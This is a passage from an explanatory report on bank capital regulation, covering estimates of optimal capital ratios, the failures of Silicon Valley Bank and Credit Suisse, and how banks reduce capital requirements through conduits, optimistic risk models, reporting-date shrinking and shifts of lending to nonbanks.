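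Most of the evidence on costs and crises in the same review supports more capital. Besides the narrower gap between the costs of equity and debt, Bank staff found that the Modigliani–Miller offset may be larger than they had assumed and that output losses after crises last longer than they had thought, in some studies for decades. Lower household and company debt in Britain supports less capital. The Committee judged that the 10% to 14% range still held and acknowledges that its benchmark is towards the lower end.

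Two American proposals are higher. Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017), economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in *An Empirical Economic Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital in the US* that the best Tier 1 ratio lies between 13% and 26%. *The Minneapolis Plan to End Too Big to Fail* (2017), from the Federal Reserve's regional bank in Minneapolis, proposed 23.5% for the largest banks, with the aim of making public rescues rare. Bank of England staff converted these and other estimates into approximate CET1 ratios:

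| Estimate | Best CET1 ratio |
|---|---|
| Bank of England staff, 2015 | 8.5% to 12.5% |
| Bank of England policymakers, without the allowance for missed risks | 9.5% |
| Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish | 11.5% to 24.5% |
| Minneapolis plan | 22% |

The table leaves out the Basel Committee's 13% because it uses an older definition of capital. The British and Minneapolis figures are further apart after conversion than their headline values of 13% and 23.5%.

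Most of the spread comes from the assumed loss in a crisis, and above all from how long the loss lasts. If a crisis leaves output 5% below its trend for four years, it costs 20% of a year's output. If output stays 3% below trend forever, the cost is 60% of a year's output at a discount rate of 5%, and 120% at 2.5%. It is hard to tell from historical data how long the loss lasts, because nobody knows what the trend would have been without the crisis. When the Bank of England sorted the studies by their assumptions, the groups overlapped a good deal, so the cost of a crisis does not explain all of the spread.

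The other large assumption concerns reforms besides capital. Since 2008 many countries have passed resolution laws, which let the authorities take over a failing bank and keep its services running while shareholders and bondholders bear the losses. The Bank of England judged that credible resolution makes crises rarer and less costly, and lowered its benchmark by about 5 points for this reason alone. In the worked example, a shift of 5 points requires expected crisis losses to fall by more than 80%. That is a large reduction to assume, since no country has yet used these laws on a very large bank.

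American regulators relied on the same literature in March 2026. They estimated that their proposals would produce an average CET1 ratio of 12.9%, which they described as within the "optimal range". Kress and his coauthors reply that estimates run as high as 31%, and that the agencies gave no principled reason for choosing a ratio below the middle of such a wide range. The Bank of England also chose the low end, but it explained why and quantified the largest of its reasons. It reviewed 14 studies published since 2015 and found that all support its benchmark or a higher one.

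The Bank also estimates that current requirements, compared with the capital that British banks had before 2008, are worth about £15 billion of output a year, or more than £500 per household. This gain is the output that would have been lost, on average, in crises that are now less likely, so no one can observe it directly.

### Capital and crises since 1870

All of these calculations depend on capital making crises less likely, and the longest historical record gives little support for that. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) collected balance sheet data for banks in 17 rich countries going back to 1870 and found that a country's ratio of bank capital to total assets did not help to predict a crisis. Rapid growth in lending was the best predictor. Heavy reliance on funding other than deposits also gave some warning, but it added little after accounting for lending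 growth.

Countries whose banks entered a crisis with more capital recovered from the recession much faster. This fits the Spanish evidence in the previous section, where companies whose banks had built larger buffers before 2008 kept more of their credit and staff.

In terms of the formula, the finding weakens the case that capital lowers the probability of a crisis and strengthens the case that it lowers the cost. Suppose that the yearly chance of a crisis is 2% whatever banks' capital is, but that better-capitalized banks leave output 2% higher in each of the five years after a crisis starts. The saving is 10% of a year's output per crisis, or 0.2% a year on average. At a cost of 0.09% of output per point of capital, that would pay for about two points. The benefit is much smaller than in the worked example, where going from 8% to 14% gained 1.8% of output a year before costs.

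The data do not rule out that higher capital makes crises less likely. Investors and regulators may have demanded more capital from banking systems they already thought dangerous, which would hide a protective effect. A national average also conceals the weakest banks, where runs tend to start. And for most of the time since the Second World War, ratios in these countries stayed within a fairly narrow, low range, so the data cannot show much about ratios two or three times as high. Still, the claim that another percentage point of capital will cut the risk of a crisis by a third rests more on models than on history.

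### March 2020 and the unused buffers

The Covid-19 lockdowns were the first severe test of the new rules. Companies lost their income within weeks and drew on their credit lines, while banks prepared for widespread defaults. The Bank of England notes that British banks went on lending and let mortgage borrowers postpone payments, whereas in 2008 banks had made the recession worse by cutting credit.

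Public support makes this episode a weaker test of the buffers. The American government gave small companies forgivable loans, and the British government guaranteed the full value of its smallest emergency loans to businesses. The Federal Reserve bought more than a trillion dollars of Treasury bonds in a few weeks to calm the market. A bank does not need much of its capital when its borrowers receive public money to pay their debts. The episode does show that well-capitalized banks will pass on help to the economy, which banks in 2008 were often too weak to do.

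Banks also avoid using their buffers. The British authorities told them they could draw on every buffer to absorb losses and keep lending. Evidence the Bank of England has gathered suggests that banks were unwilling to let their capital ratios fall below any buffer the authorities had not formally released, and would have cut lending to prevent it.

After the loss of 10 on its corporate loans described earlier, the example bank has CET1 of 42 against RWA of 640, a ratio of 6.6%. It could use its buffer, accept limits on its dividends and keep lending. But if it treats 8% as the real minimum, it must cut its RWA to 525 by shedding 115 of corporate loans, almost a quarter of those it has left. If several large banks did this at once, healthy companies would lose their credit and some would fail, causing more losses for the banks.

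Banks protect themselves from this choice by keeping more capital than the rules require. With 65 of CET1, or 10% of RWA, the example bank would still have 8.6% after the same loss and would not need to cut anything. Large British banks keep about 2% of RWA above their requirements, or some £37 billion. They do this for several reasons, including the expectations of investors and rating agencies and, according to the Bank of England, the wish to stay out of the buffers. As a result, part of the required buffer goes unused, and banks fund a second, voluntary buffer to absorb losses that the first was meant to absorb.

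Releasing a buffer works better than permitting banks to use it. The Bank of England cut its countercyclical buffer to zero in March 2020, and evidence suggests this supported lending. The cut lowered the threshold, so banks could lend more without falling below it. The Bank is now considering whether to merge the British buffers into a single releasable one and to replace the automatic limits on payouts with supervisors' judgement. Relying on judgement would again tempt supervisors to wait, which the automatic limits were meant to prevent.

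Regulators can release a buffer in a crisis only if banks have already built it up. In a 2019 review, the Bank of England estimated that the British countercyclical buffer would have had to stand at 3.5% to 5% in 2007 for banks to absorb the losses that followed without severely restricting credit. Many warning signs did not appear until 2004 or later, and an increase takes a year to come into force. The Bank responded by raising the rate it expects to set in ordinary times from about 1% to about 2%.

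### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank reported a CET1 ratio of about 12% at the end of 2022 and failed ten weeks later. As the first section described, it failed because its long-term bonds lost value when interest rates rose. Accounting rules kept the ratio high despite those losses. A bank must use the market price to value bonds it may sell, but it can use the purchase price for bonds it says it will keep until they mature. Kress and his coauthors point out that the bank moved billions of dollars of bonds into the second category, so its reported capital looked strong while its real net worth fell.

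Suppose the example bank's 200 of government bonds lose 15% of their market value. If the bank classifies them all as bonds it intends to keep, it still reports CET1 of 52 and a ratio of 8%. At market prices, it has lost 30 and its ratio is 3.4%. Its capital requirement for those bonds was zero, because their risk weight reflects the chance that the government fails to pay. The main Basel calculation does not cover interest rate risk on bonds and loans that a bank intends to keep. British supervisors add a requirement for this risk bank by bank, and the Bank of England cites Silicon Valley Bank as the reason these additions matter.

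The bank's capital was therefore a buffer against different kinds of losses from those it suffered. A parcel company could be in the same position if a rule required its routing software to allow for drivers' rest but nobody checked whether the software's map was correct.

The withdrawals were as unexpected as the losses. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on bond sales and would raise new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected requests for over $100 billion more on 10 March, when regulators closed it. Together, the withdrawals and expected requests equalled roughly four-fifths of the deposits it had held at the end of 2022, which were about $173 billion. On 12 March the government promised to protect all depositors, including those above the insurance limit.

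Rules passed in 2019 had exempted Silicon Valley Bank from the full liquidity coverage ratio (LCR). The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, estimated that under the older rules the bank would have been about 9% short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17% short in February 2023. The December shortfall would have given supervisors a formal breach to act on three months before the run. The LCR also counts bonds at market value, so the bank's losses on its bonds would have lowered the ratio even though they did not reduce its reported capital.

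Complying with the LCR would not have given Silicon Valley Bank enough liquid assets to cover the run. The Basel standard assumes that 40% of ordinary companies' uninsured deposits leave within 30 days. Uninsured deposits made up 94% of the bank's total, so if all of them had counted as ordinary company deposits, it would have needed liquid assets for an outflow of about $65 billion. Customers asked for more than twice that in two days. A bank must also be able to turn its liquid assets into cash in time, and Silicon Valley Bank had not prepared properly to borrow from the Federal Reserve against its bonds.

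No liquidity rule could cover a run on that scale at every bank. Esho and colleagues observe that no bank could survive if a very large share of its depositors left at once, because banks exist to turn short-term deposits into long-term loans. To cover the loss of four-fifths of its 650 in deposits, the example bank would need 520 in liquid assets. It has 200, so it would have to move 320 from loans to government bonds. At the yields used earlier, this would cost 6.4 a year, about 12% of its CET1, which is more than the return many shareholders expect.

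A narrower rule would be much cheaper. Regulators could double the assumed outflow to 80% only for uninsured company deposits. The example bank's net outflows would rise from 120 to 160, which its 200 of bonds would still cover. Only banks with a large share of such deposits would have to change their business, and those are the banks where this kind of run is likely. The Basel Committee has been examining what the faster runs of 2023 imply for its liquidity rules.

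### The dispute over the cause

Politicians in Washington now disagree about how much the 2019 rules are to blame for Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The 2023 review called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement", a phrase the Senate Banking Committee has quoted, but it also criticized the Federal Reserve's supervision and the looser rules. Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has never accepted that the rules were partly to blame. In June 2024, when she was a governor, she said there was no evidence that capital contributed to the failure, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2024).

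In 2026 Bowman commissioned an outside firm, Starling, to conduct a new review. The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* explains that Fed staff had carried out the earlier review quickly and with a limited scope. Bowman announced the first findings in London that September. According to the Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure*, supervisors knew or should have known about the bank's main weaknesses by March 2022, but failed to act because staff feared being wrong and nobody was sure who had the authority to decide. Starling also found that the 2019 framework did not cause these delays, and that social media did not start or speed up the run, since 96% of the online discussion came after the failure had become inevitable.

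The findings on supervisors agree with the 2023 review and are probably right. The finding on the 2019 framework concerns only why supervisors were slow. It does not settle whether the bank would have been safer under the full LCR, which would have applied however slowly the supervisors worked. Starling also found that the unrealized losses on the bank's bonds exceeded its capital. That is hard to reconcile with Bowman's 2024 statement, unless by capital she meant only the reported ratio.

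Everyone in this dispute has something to defend. The American Prospect (2026) reports that Senators Warren, Sanders and Blumenthal reminded Bowman that she had voted for the 2019 rules, and a letter to her that the Senate Banking Committee published says that both official reviews in 2023 had pointed to those rules. The Federal Reserve judged its own staff in the first review. There is also less new evidence than the announcement suggests. *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary report as an assessment of the conclusions of three earlier government reviews.

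Bowman has nevertheless begun to act on the review. In October she urged international regulators to drop "less valuable work" that she said rested on flawed assessments of the collapse, Jarvis (2026) reports. Testimony that the Federal Reserve published on 30 November cites the review to support her reorganization of its supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure*. The size of the hidden losses suggests that better supervisors would not be enough and that the way capital is measured also needs repair.

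### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse, the second-largest bank in Switzerland, is a harder case for the rules because it was subject to all of them. It reported a CET1 ratio of 14.1% and an average LCR of 144% for the end of 2022, both comfortably above the requirements. It had suffered years of scandals and trading losses, and clients had withdrawn more than 100 billion Swiss francs in the last three months of 2022. On 15 March 2023, as its share price collapsed, the Swiss central bank and the financial regulator said the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. Four days later the government arranged the bank's sale to UBS for 3 billion francs.

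Credit Suisse's reported capital was probably not simply fictitious. UBS later recorded an accounting gain of more than $25 billion on the purchase, which suggests that Credit Suisse's assets were worth a good deal more than the price. Part of the gain came from bondholders, since the regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 bonds in the sale. Those bonds had absorbed none of the bank's losses until then. Under Basel III, as Esho and colleagues explain, such bonds must take losses when the authorities decide that the bank cannot survive otherwise, or when they put in public money. Common equity had been absorbing losses all along, but clients were leaving because they expected further losses.

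A buffer covers past losses and gives some protection against future ones, but it cannot convince clients that a bank will survive. Wealthy clients who can move to another bank have little reason to wait and see. More equity would have given Credit Suisse more time to restructure and might have kept some clients from leaving. It is hard to say how much would have been enough, since the bank already had about three times the basic CET1 minimum of 4.5%.

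Credit Suisse's failure also raises doubts about the 5 percentage points that the Bank of England deducts from its capital benchmark for resolution. The Bank cites the sale of Silicon Valley Bank's small British subsidiary in 2023 as evidence that its resolution regime works. In the same month, the Swiss authorities, who had prepared to use their own regime on Credit Suisse, chose a takeover backed by public guarantees because they feared that resolving a global bank would disrupt markets. They may have been right, but if other governments would make the same choice, the deduction is too generous. Without it, the Bank's benchmark would be about 18% instead of 13%.

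## How banks reduce the requirement without reducing the risk

A bank can raise its capital ratio, which the studies in the previous section treat as a measure of safety, by lowering its risk-weighted assets (RWA) while its loans stay as likely to default as before. Economists call this regulatory arbitrage. At a requirement of 8%, every 100 the example bank cuts from its RWA frees 8 of equity, which it can use to support new loans or pay to its shareholders.

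### Choosing the riskiest asset in a category

Under Basel I, every loan to a company had a weight of 100%, however likely the company was to default. Suppose the example bank pays 3% on its debt and can lend 100 to either a strong company or a weak one. Both loans require the same capital under Basel I, but after expected losses and expenses, the loan to the strong company earns 3.9 a year and the loan to the weak one earns 5.5. The standard weights are now 20% for a company rated AA− or better and 150% for one rated below BB−.

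| | Equity behind the loan | Yearly return on that equity |
|---|---|---|
| Basel I weight, strong company | 8 | 14% |
| Basel I weight, weak company | 8 | 34% |
| Current weight, strong company | 1.6 | 59% |
| Current weight, weak company | 12 | 24% |

Under the flat weight, lending to the weak company earns shareholders more than twice as much on the same equity. Part of the difference fairly compensates them for a greater risk of unexpected losses. The rest comes from the guarantees, because insured depositors do not charge the bank more when it lends to weaker companies. Under the current weights, lending to the stronger company earns more, although the leverage ratio would stop a bank from earning 59% on its whole business.

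Finer categories reduce the problem, but each one still contains better and worse borrowers. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* explains that American banks currently apply a flat weight of 50% to ordinary mortgages with up-to-date payments. At a requirement of 8%, a bank needs $8,000 of capital for a $200,000 loan whether the house is worth $400,000 or $210,000. The Basel weights would require $3,200 for the first loan and $8,000 for the second. Under the flat rule, a bank does better to sell the safer first loan and keep the second. The American proposals of March 2026 would base the weight on the size of the loan relative to the value of the home.

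Differences in risk weights also influence which assets banks hold. Kling (2016), in *Risk-Based Capital Rules*, calculates that under the American rules before the crisis, $8 of capital could support $100 of company loans, $200 of mortgages that the bank made and kept, or $500 of mortgage securities rated AAA. The last figure dates from a 2001 rule that gave these securities a weight of 20%. Investment banks could create large AAA portions from subprime mortgages, and the rating agencies competed to rate them. Kling concludes that the weights helped cause the housing boom.

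He is a critic who would replace risk weights altogether. The rule also cannot explain the whole boom, since many buyers of the securities, such as pension funds and insurers, were outside the bank rules. But the incentive was large, because a bank that sold its mortgages and bought AAA securities backed by similar mortgages cut its capital requirement by 60%. The ratings assumed that falls in house prices would stay local, which turned out to be wrong when prices fell across the whole country.

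### Repackaging loans behind a guarantee

Between 2004 and 2007, large banks moved assets into conduits, separate companies that the banks set up and managed. A conduit bought loans and securities that ran for three to five years and paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt, mostly to money market funds. It repaid each batch of paper by selling a new one. The funds wanted a safe investment, so the bank promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

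The capital requirement depended on the wording of the bank's promise to investors. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) describe the two main versions in *Securitization without risk transfer*. Under a credit guarantee, the bank paid investors whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as if the assets were on its own balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank paid only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as covering cash shortages but not credit losses, and for years American regulators required no capital for it. From July 2004 they required a tenth of the normal amount, so $100 of company loans required $8 of capital with a credit guarantee and $0.80 with a liquidity guarantee.

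Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that also covered credit losses. The contracts typically defined default as a downgrade below investment grade, or as a rise in late payments above a set threshold. Both happen slowly, while the typical paper had 28 days left to run. An investor who heard bad news could wait for the paper to mature and collect full payment from the bank, long before the assets counted as in default. Moody's, the rating agency, explained in 2003 that a bank could finance its customers "without using the sponsor's balance sheet or holding incremental regulatory capital".

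Acharya and colleagues give several reasons to think that banks sponsored conduits to reduce their capital requirements. Growth in conduits stalled in 2001, when regulators considered raising the requirement after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts in similar vehicles. It resumed when the regulators settled on the lower charge in 2004. Spain and Portugal did not allow the reduction, and their banks did not sponsor conduits. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to total assets issued more commercial paper with liquidity guarantees, but this pattern did not appear for guarantees that brought no capital relief.

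By July 2007 conduits had $1.3 trillion of paper outstanding, more than the total of US Treasury bills. On 9 August the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities, and within a day the premium on overnight conduit paper rose from 10 basis points to 150. Investors stopped buying new paper, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion. The banks had to honour their guarantees. Every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full, and only 2.5% of all the paper defaulted, all of it under weaker guarantees.

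The losses therefore stayed with banks that had almost no capital against them. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93 billion of commercial paper outstanding, while the whole bank had $91 billion of Tier 1 capital. ABN Amro, a Dutch bank, had $69 billion of conduit paper and $31 billion of Tier 1 capital. A 5% loss on its conduits would have used up 11% of that capital, and a 15% loss a third. Acharya and colleagues put the total loss to commercial banks at $68 billion to $204 billion, but they assumed loss rates of 5% to 15%, so the range shows only the scale.

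A guarantee can give a bank a reason to choose the assets carefully, because the bank bears the losses, but this does not explain why banks preferred the one form of guarantee that cut their capital requirement. American regulators ended the special treatment of conduits in 2010.

### Shading the risk model

A bank's estimate of a borrower's probability of default is hard to check because nobody knows the true probability. Germany's introduction of Basel II in 2007 gave researchers a way around this. Supervisors approved models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years two large banks might lend to the same company when only one of them had its capital requirement tied to its estimate. Both banks still estimated the company's chance of defaulting within a year.

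Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared such pairs in the records of Germany's central bank. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower at the bank where it determined capital. The median estimate was 0.38%, and raising it by that much would increase the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%. The requirement for the example bank's corporate loans was 24 under its own models. It would be 27 or 28 with the estimates that a bank reports when they don't affect its capital.

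Banks understated risk most where they gained most from doing so. The understatement was larger at banks short of capital. It was also larger for the safest companies, because under the formula a small cut in a low risk estimate produces a large cut in the requirement. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests that they knew the real risk.

Behn and colleagues also calculated that the required capital for these loans would have been €34.7 billion, or 76%, higher if the banks had used the default rates that actually followed. This comparison is weaker evidence because the data run to 2012 and include a severe recession, in which defaults would exceed even honest estimates. But the same banks' estimates for loans still awaiting model approval did not fall short in this way, and the shortfall for the other loans persisted through the recovery.

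The banks' default estimates for existing customers hardly moved when the new rules arrived. But for loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual defaults in 2010 by about 1 percentage point more than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Loan officers could produce this result by looking for customers whom the model rated too generously. No one would need to falsify a number, so supervisors looking for falsified numbers would not detect it.

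Plosser and Santos found a similar pattern in the United States, where several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk than the other lenders to the same company.

Trading risk is easier to check because results arrive daily. The usual measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank's positions should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so losses should exceed an accurate estimate about 0.63 times a quarter on average. The World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015) reports that large banks in one study averaged 0.08 of these breaches a quarter in 2002–2006, 1.64 in 2007–2009 and 0.18 in 2010–2012.

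The models were too cautious in calm years and too optimistic in the crisis, as one would expect of any model that learns from recent prices, so these averages alone do not show gaming. Comparisons between banks provide stronger evidence. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found that when a bank's equity fell, it had substantially more breaches in the following quarter.

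A bank has many defensible ways to report less risk. After a calm year, for example, a bank that gives its model only the past year of prices will report less risk than one that includes an earlier crash. In *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected such choices from banks' reports, including the length of the data and the method of simulation. They found that reported risk differed systematically between methods and that banks with little equity chose the less conservative ones.

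Regulators penalize breaches by raising a multiplier. Under the rules that followed the 1996 amendment, a bank's requirement is at least three times its reported value at risk, rising to four times after ten breaches in 250 trading days. Suppose the true value at risk of a bank's positions is 10, which gives a requirement of 30. If the bank reports 5 and its daily results follow a bell curve, it will have about 30 breaches in 250 days. The multiplier then rises to four and the requirement is 20, which is still 10 less than if the bank had reported accurately.

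Supervisors can also withdraw permission to use the model, a more serious threat, but they must first decide that the model is at fault and not the market. When JPMorgan Chase's multiplier rose in 2025, bankers blamed the volatility that followed new tariffs, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

JPMorgan is also the best-known example of a bank adopting a model that lowered its reported risk. In 2011 managers told its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, to reduce its RWA. Selling the office's credit derivatives would have been expensive, so the traders bought others to offset them, which made the portfolio larger. In January 2012 the portfolio's value at risk exceeded the bank's limits. At the end of the month the bank adopted a new model that halved the reported figure, and the traders kept buying.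 The portfolio eventually lost $6.2 billion.

The JPMorgan office that proposed the new model held the positions that the model made look safer, as a case study by Forensic Legibility points out. The bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet had divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which understated volatility. GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reports that in May the bank restated its risk using its 2011 method, and the office's average value at risk for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. The spreadsheet error may have been honest, but an error that doubled the reported risk would have stopped the traders at once, and someone would have looked for it.

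A higher capital requirement gives banks a stronger incentive to use optimistic risk models. If the required ratio rises from 8% to 10%, a model that lowers RWA by 100 reduces required equity by 10 instead of 8. The theoretical paper *Rational blinders* concludes that if regulators respond to doubtful models only by raising the ratio, more banks may adopt optimistic ones, and risk may even rise. A parcel company that had to estimate the safety margin of its own routing software would have the same incentive to be optimistic.

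### Shrinking on the reporting date

A requirement that depends on a bank's figures on one day can be met on that day alone. Suppose a bank has Tier 1 capital of 35 and must keep a leverage ratio of 3.5%, which allows exposure of 1,000. It already has that much exposure, and it lends another 100 overnight to other financial firms, against government bonds. Its exposure is then 1,100 and its ratio is 3.2%. On the last day of the quarter it does not renew the overnight loans, and it reports 3.5%. The next morning it lends the 100 again.

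This costs the bank one night's interest. Its borrowers have to find 100 elsewhere on a night when other banks are also cutting back their lending, so overnight interest rates often jump at the end of a quarter. Munyan (2015) found that foreign banks' dealers withdrew about $170 billion from one American overnight market at each quarter-end. Many of these banks' home regulators measured leverage on that date, whereas American banks reported a daily average.

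Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed in September 2008, did something similar to impress investors. Shortly before a quarter ended, it raised cash against bonds that it promised to buy back a few days later, recorded the deals as sales, and used the cash to repay other debts. At the end of its second quarter in 2008, this removed about $50 billion from its balance sheet.

Systemic surcharges also give banks a reason to make temporary cuts at year-end. A bank's score depends on items such as its derivatives and its lending to other financial firms, and a bank just above a threshold gains a lot from a small cut. Moving from the 1.5% bracket to the 1% bracket lowers the example bank's CET1 requirement by 3.25. Aiken and colleagues propose that American banks calculate several of these items as an average of daily or monthly values over the year, to discourage such cuts. They would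 also set the surcharge in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5, so crossing one threshold would lower the example bank's requirement by only 0.65.

### When the lending leaves the banks

Lending can also move to firms that the bank rules do not cover. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, counts about half of the world's financial assets outside banks. That half includes the assets of pension funds, insurers and investment funds, many of which make few loans, so the figure overstates how much lending the banks have lost. The shift is clearest in American mortgages and in loans to companies.

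Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018) report in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* that nonbanks' share of new American mortgages nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. They found that banks cut back in places where their regulatory burden grew more, and nonbanks filled part of the gap. Using a model of the whole market, they attributed about 60% of the nonbanks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

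The 60% includes the effects of capital requirements, lawsuits over earlier mortgages, the treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments for a fee, and supervision by a new consumer protection agency. Online lenders charged 14 to 16 basis points more than other lenders, so their customers were paying for convenience. Nonbank lenders also sell most of their mortgages into securities that government-backed agencies guarantee, so taxpayers still bear much of the risk that homeowners default.

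*The Rise of Shadow Banking* (Irani, Iyer and colleagues, 2021) examines corporate loans using US regulators' register of large shared loans and unexpected features of the Basel III rules. Banks with less capital reduced their share of each loan, especially when the loan had a high capital requirement, and nonbanks bought what they sold. Because several lenders share each loan, the researchers could separate the effect of a bank's lack of capital from that of the borrower's quality.

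In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Michelle Bowman says that many requirements pushed activity into the less regulated nonbank sector. Aiken and colleagues write more cautiously that excessive requirements "may have accelerated" the shift. The estimates earlier in the report make the cautious version more plausible. Ten extra percentage points of equity add perhaps 25 to 45 basis points to a bank's loan rates, while funds that lend directly to companies usually charge much more than banks. Their customers pay for a quick decision or a larger loan than any bank would make. Capital requirements probably matter most when a bank and a nonbank offer nearly the same loan, as with ordinary mortgages or a slice of a large shared loan.

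Lending outside banks can be safer. A fund whose investors have committed their money for ten years does not face a run, and its losses fall on people who agreed to bear them. The danger comes from nonbanks that rely on short-term borrowing, as the conduits did. Irani and colleagues found that in 2008, these nonbanks were less likely to renew loans, and the prices of the loans they held swung more.

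Banks also lend to the firms that replaced them as lenders. Suppose a fund makes 100 of company loans, using 30 from its investors and 70 borrowed from the example bank. If the bank's loan to the fund qualifies for a weight of 20%, the bank needs 1.1 of CET1, compared with 8 if it had made the company loans itself. Much of the risk has moved to the fund's investors, who would bear the whole loss if the company loans lost 25. But the bank now depends on the fund's valuation of its loans, and many funds may ask for cash at once in a crisis. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said that American banks' credit commitments to nonbanks exceeded $2.6 trillion in the second half of 2025, according to Orrick's *Fed Governor Barr issues warning on bank deregulation and nonbank risks* (2026). He uses the figure to argue against loosening bank rules to help banks compete, because problems at nonbanks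 would then spread to banks with less capital.

A synthetic risk transfer moves the risk of loans to investors while the loans stay with the bank. Suppose the example bank selects 100 of its company loans, and investors deposit 10 with it and agree to bear the first 10 of losses. The bank counts the remaining 90 at a weight of 20%, so its requirement falls from 8 to 1.4. If investors want 7% a year on top of ordinary interest, the bank pays 0.7 a year, which is nearly 11% of the 6.6 of equity it frees. That is more than the 7 percentage points assumed earlier as the gap between the cost of equity and the cost of debt, so the deal suits a bank that has profitable loans to make and does not want to issue shares.

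In these deals, unlike the conduits, the investors hand over the money at the start. But if the protection ends before the loans do and investors will not renew it during a recession, the requirement returns to 8 when the bank is least able to meet it. And if the investors borrowed their 10 from another bank, part of the risk is still in the banking system.

### What each remedy gives up

Regulators have responded mostly with cruder measures, reasoning that a rough measure the bank cannot influence can be better than a precise one it controls. Behn and colleagues cite Glaeser and Shleifer, who argued in 2001 that simple rules can work better when enforcement is difficult.

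The output floor limits what a bank can gain by understating risk in its models to 27.5% of the standard requirement, but it brings back the problem of flat categories. Suppose the floor already binds on the example bank, which can lend 100 to one of two unrated companies that its models weight at 30% and 90%. Under the models alone, the loans would need 2.4 and 7.2 of CET1. With the floor, each needs 5.8, which is 8% of 72.5, and the riskier company again looks like the better deal. The floor penalizes a bank that models risk honestly for lending safely, but it limits the damage when a bank understates risk, and the German evidence suggests that this happens often enough to justify the floor.

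The leverage ratio has no risk weights for banks to understate, but it brings back the preference for risky borrowers. If equity of 3.5% of assets were the only rule, the loan to the strong company above would return 29% on equity and the loan to the weak one 74%, a wider gap than under Basel I. As a backstop, the ratio would have affected conduits if regulators had counted the full amount of every guarantee.

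Averaging a bank's figures over the year makes temporary cuts less effective. A bank that cuts an item by 100 for one day at year-end lowers its year-end figure by 100, an average of twelve month-end figures by 8, and a daily average by about 0.3. The average also describes the bank's year more accurately. However, averaging takes extra work and is slower to reflect real changes. If a bank doubles its derivatives in November, that year's average will show only a small increase.

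The more detailed a standard formula is, the more inputs banks can influence. Under the Basel weights, a $330,000 mortgage on a home valued at $410,000 exceeds 80% of the home's value and gets a risk weight of 40%. If the home is valued at $420,000, the weight falls to 30%. At a capital ratio of 8%, that 2.4% increase in the valuation cuts the required capital by a quarter, or $2,640. The bank usually chooses the valuer. A valuation is still far easier to check than a statistical model, because an inspector can order a second one.

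Supervisors could also check a bank's risk estimates against a measure the bank needs for its own business, such as the interest rates it charges. Behn and colleagues found that interest rates predicted defaults better than the estimates banks reported. A supervisor could question a bank that charges a high rate to a company it calls safe. If interest rates determined the capital requirement, banks could lower the rates and charge fees instead, so they would probably work better as a warning than as part of the formula.

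Supervisors also influence how much banks shade their risk estimates. *Model-based capital regulation*, a 2025 review by the same three economists, reports that greater distance between banks and their supervisors limits banks' discretion. Inspectors who work inside a bank may come to accept its view of its models. The review favours simpler measures such as leverage ratios.

### Internal models in the 2026 American proposal

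The largest American banks must meet the stricter of the standard and the model-based capital requirements, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. Models can therefore raise these banks' requirements but not lower them below the standard calculation, whereas European banks can use models to go below it, as far as the output floor allows.

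The March 2026 proposal to abolish the model-based calculation for credit and operational risk would therefore prevent little gaming. It would remove some cost, but also a second calculation that occasionally produced a higher capital requirement than the standard weights. The new standard calculation would use loan-to-value ratios for mortgages, the payment history of some retail borrowers, and banks' own assessments of companies' creditworthiness.

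That last item gives some judgement back to the banks. American law does not let regulators rely on credit ratings. For countries with such a restriction, the Basel text sets a weight of 65% for companies that the bank itself considers investment grade and 100% for most others. With a CET1 requirement of 8%, a bank needs 2.8 less CET1 on a loan of 100 if it places the borrower in the better group. Each bank makes a single yes-or-no decision about each company, so supervisors can compare banks that lend to the same borrower, as Plosser and Santos did.

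Banks could still use internal models for trading, where data are good enough, and Mondaq describes a framework that measures risk desk by desk. This makes a bad model easier to find, because profits on one desk cannot hide unexpected losses on another. But Aiken and colleagues say that the proposal gives more credit than the Basel standard does for diversification, the tendency of losses on some positions to coincide with gains on others. This benefit is also an estimate, and it tends to fail in a crisis, when many prices fall together.

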